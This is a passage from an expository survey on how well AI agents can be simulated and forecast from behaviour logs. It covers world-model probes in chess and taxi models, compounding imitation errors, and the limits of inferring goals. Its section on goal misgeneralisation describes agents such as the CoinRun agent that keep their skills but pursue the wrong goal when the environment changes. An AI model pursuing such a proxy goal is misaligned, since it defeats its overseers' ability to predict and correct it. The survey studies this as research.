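An earlier, even smaller model shows how one apparent aim can consist of several separate habits. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom and Colognese (2023) trained a one-layer decision transformer on runs through a grid with moving obstacles. Reaching a green square gives a reward of up to 1, with less for slower runs, and hitting a wall or an obstacle gives a reward of −1.

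The model achieved the returns it was asked for at −1, 0 and close to 1, but the curve between these points was S-shaped. When asked for 0.3, it tended to get about 0.8. Getting 0.3 requires arriving late by a particular amount, and few runs in the training data did so. MemoryDT also failed to learn the link between return and time taken, so both models can simulate success and failure, but not slow success.

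When asked for −1, the obstacle model correctly avoids the green square. Bloom and Colognese disabled parts of the network one at a time by replacing their output with an average. When they disabled one of the two attention heads, which move information between tokens, the model entered the green square from above. They had to disable a different part of the network to make it enter from the left. Avoiding the green square therefore depended on separate mechanisms for separate approaches, though it looks like a single aim from outside.

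Some of the model's behaviour came from its input format. The format coded an obstacle as 6 and the goal, a green square, as 8. This made the two numerically similar, and early versions of the model avoided both. The green square was always the same colour and in the same corner, so the model couldn't learn from the log whether the agent was seeking the colour or the corner. Bloom describes the analysis as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence.

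### Chess players, strong and weak

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers on 16 million online chess games written as plain text. The models received no rules and no picture of the board. The larger model still played legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe could read the contents of each square from the model's activity with 99.6% accuracy. The baseline for that figure is 74.7%, the accuracy of the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

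A second probe classified players as rated either below 1550 or above 2050 in Elo, a measure of chess skill. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe of the untrained network. Ratings don't appear in the text, so the model must have inferred skill from the moves.

Karvonen then edited the model's internal board. He picked a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece from the model's internal activity. If the model uses this board, its next moves should be legal on a board without the piece. The moves were legal in 92% of cases, compared with 41% without the edit. The edit also blurred the model's representation of other pieces.

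He edited skill in a similar way, by adding the average difference in the model's activity between strong and weak players' games. In normal games against a weak chess program, this raised the larger model's win rate only from 70% to 72%, while subtracting the difference cut it to 12%. The edit helped much more when games started with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 17% to 43%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such openings as weak players' games, so the model had probably been predicting weak moves to match. This is the same effect as MemoryDT's shift towards the noisier agent.

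A model can also predict people's mistakes without making them the way people do. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the move a human with a given rating would play. The study used more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder for the weakest players and the best move for strong ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating. Retraining only the final layer to pick the best move raised the model's accuracy for the weakest players from 14% to 83% on new positions. So even when the model predicted a blunder, its internal activity contained most of the information needed to avoid it.

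A real beginner often blunders because they haven't seen the threat, whereas Maia-2 encodes the threat and predicts the blunder anyway. This difference doesn't affect a forecast of the next move, but it could matter to a teacher who wants to simulate how a beginner would respond to a hint. Depth of processing also seems to change with skill. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports this change and compares it to the way human players plan further ahead as they improve.

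### Taxi rides without a map

Chess models predict legal moves and represent the board internally. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of such a representation. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, columns are rarely full. A model that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, therefore makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

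Three transformers were trained on turn-by-turn directions for rides through Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections. Each sequence listed the ride's origin and destination before its turns. One model was trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths computed after the map's distances were randomly altered, and the third on random walks. All three chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time.

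Vafa and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which requires the model to allow the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. They also simulated detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

| Training rides | Agreement between routes to the same place | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, 10% random turns |
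|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

A map drawn from the random-walk model's rides contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The paper concluded that none of the models had recovered the street map.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found a good map inside the random-walk model after all. The researchers could read the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and could predict with 89% accuracy where a given turn would lead. They also changed the model's internal position to an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model then chose the correct turn from the new position, compared with 8% for edits using random intersections.

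The model made illegal turns because it lost track of its position on the map. The test rides were much longer than the training rides, and 57% of the failures occurred after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go, a situation that made up only 0.1% of the training data. In those cases, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on the hardest detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so losing track of position doesn't explain every failure.

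Beckmann and colleagues therefore overturn the conclusion for the random-walk model, but not for the other two. They could reliably read only 13% of intersections in the model trained on shortest paths and 17% in the one trained on noisy shortest paths. Random walks cover many routes that no sensible driver would take, and there were more of them in the training data. This is a difficulty for simulating a competent agent, because such an agent's logs look more like shortest paths. It also gives a reason for Bloom's decision to add noisy episodes.

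### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in physics. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that described those predictions.

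Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A model that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions recovered Newton's law.

This shows that the transformer didn't apply gravity when it learned a new task, but not what it used to predict orbits, which can be predicted without using forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained new transformers on a simpler version of the problem, with plain coordinates in place of the original 7,000 bins. A model given 100 past positions encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly, while a model given just two positions did the reverse.

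The ellipse model predicted familiar orbits more accurately, so choosing a model by its accuracy on those orbits would have meant choosing the one that had not learned the law. But if a passing star nudged the planet into a new orbit, an ellipse fitted to the whole history would mix the old orbit with the new one, while a model based on force would need only the latest two positions. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models generalise better to unfamiliar situations.

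### What counts as evidence of a goal

A successful probe shows that a model's activity contains some information, but the model may not use it. Probes can recover several descriptions of the same situation, and Vafa and colleagues point out that probing doesn't show which one the model uses to make its predictions. A failed probe is inconclusive too, since the information may be there in a form the probe can't extract. The researcher also has to know what to look for, which is easy for a chessboard and much harder for an unknown agent's goal.

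Interventions provide better evidence because they test whether the model uses the information it represents. They still cover only the situations the researcher tries, and a large edit can push the model's activity into a state that never occurs naturally. To show that a model represents a goal, an edit should redirect behaviour from many starting points, with the route adapting to each, rather than just change one action.

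The taxi model comes closest to this standard. Beckmann and colleagues found a "goal compass", a pattern of activity that encodes the direction from the current intersection to the destination. When they set it to a new direction, the model headed that way for up to 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, more than 99% of the model's turns were still legal, but it reached only 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%.

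Yet the walks in that model's training data were random, and the recorded destination was probably just where each walk stopped. Knowing the end point is enough to make a random walk look purposeful. If a walker tosses a fair coin to choose east or west for each of ten steps and finishes four steps east of the start, seven steps must have gone east. A model that knows the length and end point should therefore predict east with probability 0.7 at the first step, even though the walker had no preference. The compass is a real part of the simulator and improves its predictions, but the walker may have had no goal for it to match.

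The model's input also included the destination, just as MemoryDT's included the instruction. Neither model had to infer a goal that the agent never displayed. The chess models did infer a hidden property, the player's skill, but we can't determine what a player wants from their skill.

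## Why do simulated trajectories drift away from the agent's own?

A simulator learns from the target agent's histories, but when it generates a run, it has to continue from histories it produced itself. It can therefore predict almost every step of a log correctly and still generate runs that the agent never would. This drift has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Small errors that add up

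Suppose a simulator of a deterministic agent picks the wrong action 1% of the time, independently at each step. When we score it along a 100-step log, it makes one mistake on average, and each prediction starts from the agent's logged path regardless of earlier mistakes. In a rollout, the simulator continues from its own actions, so a single mistake takes it off the agent's path. The chance that it gets through 100 steps without deviating is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

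Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the rest of the run can get. Let ε be the error rate in the situations that the agent itself reaches, and T the number of steps. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps, with a probability of at most ε at each. In the worst case, it leads somewhere the log doesn't cover, and the simulator gets everything after that wrong, which costs at most T. With T chances of a first mistake, each with probability ε and a cost of up to T, the expected extra cost is at most

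T² × ε.

With a 1% chance of error at each step, a simulator that never recovers gets about 0.5 steps wrong in a 10-step run and 37 in a 100-step run, or about 70 times as many errors in a run ten times as long. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems show this quadratic growth. In others, the simulator soon recovers, and errors grow only in proportion to the length of the run. A maze agent can usually undo a wrong turn, but a Sokoban player who pushes a box into a corner can't get it out.

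### When longer runs do no harm

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. But a log of longer runs also contains more evidence about the agent, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

Suppose we have 1,000 candidate policies for a deterministic agent, one of them exactly right, and we discard every candidate that disagrees with any of 1,000 recorded runs. A candidate that would deviate somewhere in at least 1% of runs survives with probability at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The chance that any candidate that bad survives is therefore at most about 4%. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the runs, because any deviation that a longer run makes possible can also occur in the recorded runs, where it would get the candidate discarded.

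Foster and colleagues prove a general version of this for the log-probability loss used in behavioural cloning. For a deterministic agent, the guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the run if the total reward is bounded, the model can represent the agent's policy, and the same parameters govern every step. A model with a separate rule for each step has more to learn as runs get longer. In that setting, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the agent. Foster and colleagues also cloned a simulated walking robot and an Atari player, and found that the clones' shortfall in normalised reward stayed level or shrank slightly as runs got longer.

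Many agents that people want to simulate don't meet these conditions. If the agent acts partly at random and the total reward can grow with the length of the run, quadratic growth can occur again. A transformer may also be unable to represent an agent such as MuZero, which runs a search before every move.

Continuous actions are a further problem, because a simulator that predicts a steering angle is always at least slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially, even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away. If each step multiplied an error in a car's position by 1.1, a tenth of a millimetre would become more than a metre after 100 steps.

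The proof uses two systems that can't be distinguished using the log. Each has an expert whose corrections keep it stable but would destabilise the other. A simulator that copies the corrections will therefore destabilise one of the systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would imitate both experts poorly.

The proof covers smooth policies that are deterministic or add the same noise in every state. Robot builders already use methods that avoid these limits, such as action chunking, in which the policy carries out several actions before observing again, and diffusion policies, which can vary their randomness in more complicated ways. In a simulated test, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further.

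Recorded runs that spread widely enough around the agent's usual path can also solve the problem, even with plain cloning. To collect such runs without changing the agent, we could push it off course and record how it responds, but this requires control over its environment.

### Asking the agent about new situations

If we can question the agent, we can collect exactly the data that the simulator lacks. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), first trains a simulator on the agent's log. It then runs the simulator, asks the agent what it would have done in each situation the simulator reached, adds the answers to the log and retrains. After enough rounds, the log covers the situations that the simulator gets itself into. The extra cost is then at most about

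u × T × ε,

where ε is now the error rate in those situations, and u is the most that one mistake could cost if the agent took over straight afterwards. When mistakes are easy to undo, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. When they aren't, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of ordinary cloning.

Language-model agents drift in the same way. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained smaller coding models on runs by stronger ones and found that the smaller models' histories grew less like the stronger models' as a run went on. To correct this, they let the smaller model start a task and had the stronger one take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the smaller model spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the stronger model took over and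 fixed it. Compared with training on the stronger model's complete runs, training on its part of these shared runs raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by a relative 13% to 14%.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original method. At each turn, either the smaller model or the stronger one acts. The smaller model acts more often as training continues, but the stronger model always supplies the action to learn from. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% of the SWE-bench tasks after this training, 3.9 percentage points more than with the best alternative they tried. The method needs only the stronger model's answers, so it also works with commercial models that hide their probabilities.

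Li and colleagues also report that their training reduced the drift. But both groups mainly aimed to solve more tasks, not to copy the stronger model, and Lauffer and colleagues discarded runs that failed the software tests. Discarding failures makes sense when training a model to program well, but a simulator trained this way would learn to predict that the agent never fails.

Generative adversarial imitation learning can be used when the agent can't be queried but its environment is available. One network learns to tell the simulator's runs from the agent's, while the simulator learns to produce runs that the network mistakes for the agent's. Because the simulator trains on its own runs, it learns to avoid errors that would take it off course later. This is a form of closed-loop training, in which the simulator's actions determine the states it faces next.

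In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) apply adversarial imitation learning to recorded highway traffic and add a layer that replaces dangerous actions with safe ones. They prove that the imitation error grows linearly with the length of the run if the layer is present during training. Adding the layer only after training can make the error grow quadratically, because the layer takes the simulator into situations it has not encountered before. They acknowledge that the layer can make a simulation unrealistic when real drivers take risks, although simulators without one may crash far more often than people do.

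### Braking because the brake light is on

A simulator can also learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and this light predicts braking very well because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking.

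Suppose a log of 1,000 steps contains ten stretches of braking, each ten steps long. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first step of each stretch and the first step after it, so it is 98% accurate. But a car that follows this rule starts with the light off, so it never brakes.

Held-out recordings don't reveal the problem, because they come from the same driver. In driving results that de Haan and colleagues cite, a network given the car's past path predicted held-out recordings better than one without it. When the two networks drove, the first covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the Atari game Pong, where adding the previous action to the screen improved the network's predictions but made it play worse.

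We could hide the dashboard, but with an unfamiliar agent we rarely know which inputs to hide. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that can work with any combination of inputs hidden, then looked for the right combination in two ways. First, they asked the expert about the situations where different combinations disagreed most. On two simple control tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for one task and tens of thousands for the other. Second, they let the network act with different combinations hidden and favoured those that earned the most reward. This took only tens of runs on the simple tasks and also worked on Atari games, where asking the expert had not helped.

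Choosing by reward is risky for a forecaster. If the target agent brakes because of the light, the search will remove a flaw that the simulator should reproduce. *GABRIL* (2025) requires eye-tracking data from a human demonstrator, which it uses to guide the network towards the right inputs.

### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

The brake light becomes more misleading if the driver can see a hazard that the simulator can't. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. The light is evidence of a hazard in the log, but in a rollout it shows only that the simulator has braked.

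*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this kind of error self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens it, but the log doesn't record what the expert was told. A simulator trained on the log opens each box half the time. Because the chosen box always contained the prize in the log, the simulator then predicts the prize with certainty, when the true probability is 50%.

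We can remove the error by treating the simulator's own action as an intervention, meaning something set from outside that carries no information about its usual causes. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the simulator then observes. The ordinary update and the corrected one are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken the action. The simulator still updates its estimate of θ from the action's result, but no longer from the action itself.

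Ortega and colleagues compare the ordinary and corrected updates using five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the simulator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The ordinary update raises the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 33%, because it treats the choice as the expert's, and that evidence outweighs the loss. The corrected update counts only the loss and lowers the probability to 8%. In three 20-round simulations with each update, the ordinary one settled on the wrong machine twice, while the corrected one found the best machine every time.

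A simulator can safely treat its own actions as evidence when the hidden fact is only which agent it is imitating, as in the mixture of two maze agents, because either agent is a valid one to imitate. But its actions can't determine where the prize is, so treating them as evidence of the prize's location leads to error. This error also disappears if the same model generates both the environment and the actions, because the model then puts the prize in whichever box it opened, which correctly reproduces the expert's runs.

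A trained network can't switch to the corrected update, because it has learned only the ordinary probabilities. Ortega and colleagues instead let the simulator act during training while an expert that knows the hidden fact supplies the action it would have taken at each step. This resembles DAgger, but it is necessary even if the simulator predicts the log perfectly. They leave open how to learn the correction from logs alone. When the simulator departs from a logged run, the log doesn't show what would have followed, and another run that starts with the same action may have had a different hidden fact. More logs don't help without some assumption about what the expert knew.

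Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found a remedy that requires access to the environment but no further expert data. They trained a transformer on runs by experts who always knew the code to a 15-switch padlock. The first ten digits of the code never changed and the last five were random, so the model could learn only the first ten. But it predicted that the lock would open whatever it entered. Retraining the model on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, cut a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no way to predict the last five digits. Retraining therefore makes a simulator's confidence more accurate, but a forecaster still needs the code to predict what the expert will enter.

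Language models can delude themselves in the same way. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model guesses the author of a research paper and then treats the guess as a fact in the rest of its answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related effect, in which models make more errors once their history contains their own errors. The mixture formula offers one explanation, since a history full of mistakes is more likely to come from a careless author. Asking models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on older ones. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect doesn't depend on model size, but it disappears when models reason before answering.

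Simulated users can drift too. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes researchers who compare two AI assistants by having each talk to a simulated user with the same written persona. The model playing the user may start to act like a serious athlete in one conversation and like someone less active in the other. If one user is happier, we can't tell whether the assistant was better or the user was easier to please. Adding the relevant traits to the persona reduces the problem, but the researcher has to know which traits matter.

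### Better than the agents it copies

Even a model with perfect probabilities can produce the wrong behaviour if we sample from it at a low temperature, which favours its most likely actions. Suppose an agent plays the best move 40% of the time and each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A perfect model sampled at temperature 1 does the same. At temperature 0.5 it plays the best move 73% of the time, and near 0 it almost always does.

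In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on games by people rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The 1500 model did not outperform the players it was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at temperature 1 can't produce this improvement if every player is equally represented in every position. The model then performs as well as its sources do on average, which can't be better than the best of them. A low temperature works more like a majority vote, so if weak players blunder in different ways, no single blunder gets many votes and the good move wins. This doesn't help when players make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why the third model didn't improve, since the games it learned from were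 less varied. For the model trained on players up to 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions.

A simulator that always takes the most likely action leaves out the agent's occasional mistakes, which makes a chess player stronger but is a serious error in a forecast. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it will fail in 63% of 100-step runs, but the simulator will never fail. Sampling at temperature 1 fixes this without extra data, but only if the simulator's probabilities are accurate. Networks give small probabilities to absurd actions that the agent would never take, and a long run will eventually include some of them. Lowering the temperature suppresses both these actions and the agent's real mistakes.

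Retraining a simulator on its own successes has a similar effect. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on all possible games of tic-tac-toe and asked it to win against a random opponent. Playing first, it scored 0.71, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After two rounds of training on games it had played itself, it scored 0.83, but it had become a less accurate model of the games it was first trained on.

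Simulated users can also be too good. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, more alike and less easily frustrated than the people, and assistants succeeded more often with them than with real users. Changing the temperature wouldn't fix this bias, because the model's probabilities are wrong. The standard remedy, according to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), is to train on records of real users. *TRACER* (2026) argues against training simulators one reply at a time, as earlier methods did, and proposes matching whole simulated conversations to human ones. This is closed-loop training again, and it needs complete human conversations for comparison and an assistant for the simulator to talk to.

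## What does past behaviour reveal about behaviour in a new environment?

A drifting simulator reaches situations missing from the log, but it stays in the environment the log came from. Forecasters often want to know how the agent will behave in a different environment, such as a new hospital for a medical agent or another country's roads for a self-driving car. As with the blue sign, a simulator that was perfect in the old environment can still be wrong in the new one.

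### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the hazards but mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end.

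In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. To distinguish this from an agent simply getting stuck, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable a run would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, they estimated a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, compared with 7% for an agent that got lost when its starting point changed.

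The same problem appeared in other games. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent, rewarded for opening chests, trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them, although it needed only half.

Watching the CoinRun agent skip the coin isn't enough to tell whether it is trying to reach the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. A forecaster using those estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there.

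Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score also helps. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that continued to learn in the new levels, without any information about rewards there, went for the coin.

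Training levels with moved coins help a forecaster because they make the agent more likely to pursue the coin, and because the log then records how the agent responds when the coin is moved.

### What the records can rule out

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what an observer can conclude with certainty from records of an agent's behaviour. They assume that the agent has an internal model of its environment and makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The model is a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of other variables and hidden factors. We can change one equation, for instance by fixing a variable at some value, and calculate what follows.

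The observer can't see the internal model but assumes that it is "grounded" in the training environment. This means that for every available decision, the model gives the true probabilities of what would happen in that environment. Many different models can meet this condition.

The preference gap between two decisions is the agent's expected utility from one minus its expected utility from the other, with utility scaled from 0 to 1. We can rule out a decision in a new environment if some alternative is better under every internal model that fits the records. The agent is weakly predictable there if we can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one.

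Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical agent that chooses between two treatments. Utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and blood pressure is coded as 0 or 1. The records show the following:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1 in 2 | All |
| 0 | 60% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

Overall, 40% of patients recover with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1, so the agent prefers treatment 1.

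Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Nothing changes for the 40% whose blood pressure would have been 1 anyway. They contribute 0.2 to the recovery rate for treatment 0 and 0.4 to the rate for treatment 1. But the records don't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment with a blood pressure of 1, so the agent could believe almost anything about them.

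Suppose the agent could have either of two internal models, both of which fit the records perfectly. The first predicts that none of these patients would recover with treatment 0 and two thirds would recover with treatment 1. An agent with this model expects overall recovery rates of 0.2 with treatment 0 and 0.8 with treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 1. The second model predicts that all of these patients would recover with treatment 0 and none with treatment 1. An agent with this model expects overall rates of 0.8 and 0.4, so it chooses treatment 0.

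Across all the models that fit, the expected recovery rate ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0 and from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1. The preference gap in favour of treatment 1 therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Because it could be positive or negative, we can't rule out either treatment.

Theorem 1 turns this into a general test. Let z be the new fixed value, Y the utility, and P_d(z) the share of cases that would have the value z anyway under decision d. If the agent has no other information about the case, we can rule out a decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

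P_d(z) × E_d[Y | z] > P_{d*}(z) × E_{d*}[Y | z] + 1 − P_{d*}(z).

The left side is the worst result the agent could expect from d, and the right side is the best it could expect from d*. The full theorem also covers agents that see further information before deciding. When the test fails for a decision, Bellot and colleagues can always construct two internal models that fit the records, one in which that decision is better than the alternatives and one in which it is not.

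The result depends heavily on P(z). With the recovery rates in the table, we could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two thirds of the patients already had a blood pressure of 1. If the decision doesn't affect how often z occurs, we can rule out something only when P(z) is above one half, even if one decision always succeeds at z and the other always fails. More records of the same kind don't help, because they leave P(z) unchanged. For a blue sign that never appears in the log, P(z) is zero.

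This standard is demanding because an observer must be right about every internal model that fits, however odd. A forecaster who assumes that some models are more likely than others can still give probabilities.

### Unknown changes and beliefs about fairness

So far the observer has known exactly what changed. Suppose instead that the agent learns only that blood pressure "works differently" at a new hospital. Theorem 3 shows that we then can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain. The agent might believe that every patient at the new hospital has the opposite blood pressure to what they would have had before. None of the recorded outcomes would then apply, and the preference gap could be as low as −1 in either direction.

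Some data from the new setting can help. Suppose the agent and the observer both know that 90% of patients at the new hospital have a blood pressure of 1. The gap in favour of treatment 1 for those patients is then at least −0.55. The gap in favour of treatment 0 could still be −1, so the data rules out some beliefs but does not rule out either treatment.

Theorem 5 is about whether an agent considers its own decisions fair. Bellot and colleagues use a counterfactual definition, by which a decision is fair to a person if the agent would expect the same utility from it had that person belonged to another group. Suppose a lending agent gets a utility of 1 when a loan is repaid, and 70% of borrowers in one group repay. The agent might believe that all of these borrowers would have repaid had they belonged to another group, or that none would have. The fairness gap, which is the expected utility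 had they belonged to the other group minus the expected utility in their own, could therefore be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3.

The range always has a width of 1 and includes 0, because the records never show the same person in both groups. Behaviour alone therefore can't show that an agent intends to be unfair by this definition, or that it is close to fair. We can still count how often the agent lends to each group, which for many purposes matters more than its beliefs.

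The records do limit what an agent can believe about harm, if harm means that the patient would have recovered with the other treatment. In the medical example, only 40% of patients recover with treatment 0, so the agent cannot believe that treatment 1 harms more than 40% of patients.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Real agents will rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example under weaker ones. The table gives the lowest possible preference gap in favour of each treatment. We can rule out a treatment only if the lowest possible gap in favour of the other is above zero.

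| What the observer assumes | Gap in favour of treatment 1 | Gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding and known utility | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's probabilities are off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing about the agent's utility | −1 | −1 |

(The figures in the second row come from random sampling, which slightly understates the worst case.)

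An agent may also maximise utility imperfectly. If it reliably rejects a decision only when another is better by some margin λ, the difference in Theorem 1 must exceed λ instead of 0. With a margin of 0.1, the required share of patients with a blood pressure of 1 rises from 67% to 73%.

The assumption about utility is probably the hardest to defend. The CoinRun agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, so an observer who took this reward to be its utility would have expected it to go to the coin. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) object in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that even the relaxed version covers only proxies that remain correlated with the real goal when the environment changes. In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level always coincided during training, but usually did not once the coin was moved.

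Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous if two goals have the same best policies throughout training. They prove that if a training method does not distinguish between agents that perform perfectly in such an environment, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Actual training methods favour some goals over others, so the proof shows that this failure is possible but not how likely it is.

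The observer also needs to know the results of every decision, so the agent must sometimes have tried decisions it doesn't favour. The bounds assume unlimited data and an environment without feedback loops, and they don't apply directly to an agent that follows fixed rules regardless of expected utility.

More information, such as a second training environment, can narrow the bounds considerably. Suppose the new environment fixes two variables, and each already has its new value in 70% of cases, independently of the other. Both have their new values in only 49% of cases, so we can't rule out anything. But if the agent is also grounded in an environment where one of the two was fixed at its new value, that share rises to 70%. With the same recovery rates as before, this is enough to rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding an environment of this kind never makes the bounds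 looser.

Knowledge of causes can help even more. If the agent's model contains no hidden factor that affects both blood pressure and recovery, the patients who had a blood pressure of 1 are representative of everyone. The agent then expects recovery rates of 100% with treatment 1 and 50% with treatment 0, so it will choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also tighten under a weaker condition, in which this holds only among patients who share some other recorded feature. But the agent itself has to believe in this causal structure, and it isn't enough for the observer to know that it is true.

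### Bad at winning or good at losing

Someone who loses nearly every game of chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Watching more of their games won't necessarily show which.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy:

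p(R) = π.

The planner, which maps a reward function to a policy, contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. An agent's behaviour is therefore compatible with every possible goal if we make no assumptions about how rational the agent is.

A natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. They argue that this doesn't work, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Take the maze agent that always turns left. Three of the simplest explanations are:

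- It has no preferences, and its planner outputs "left" whatever the reward.
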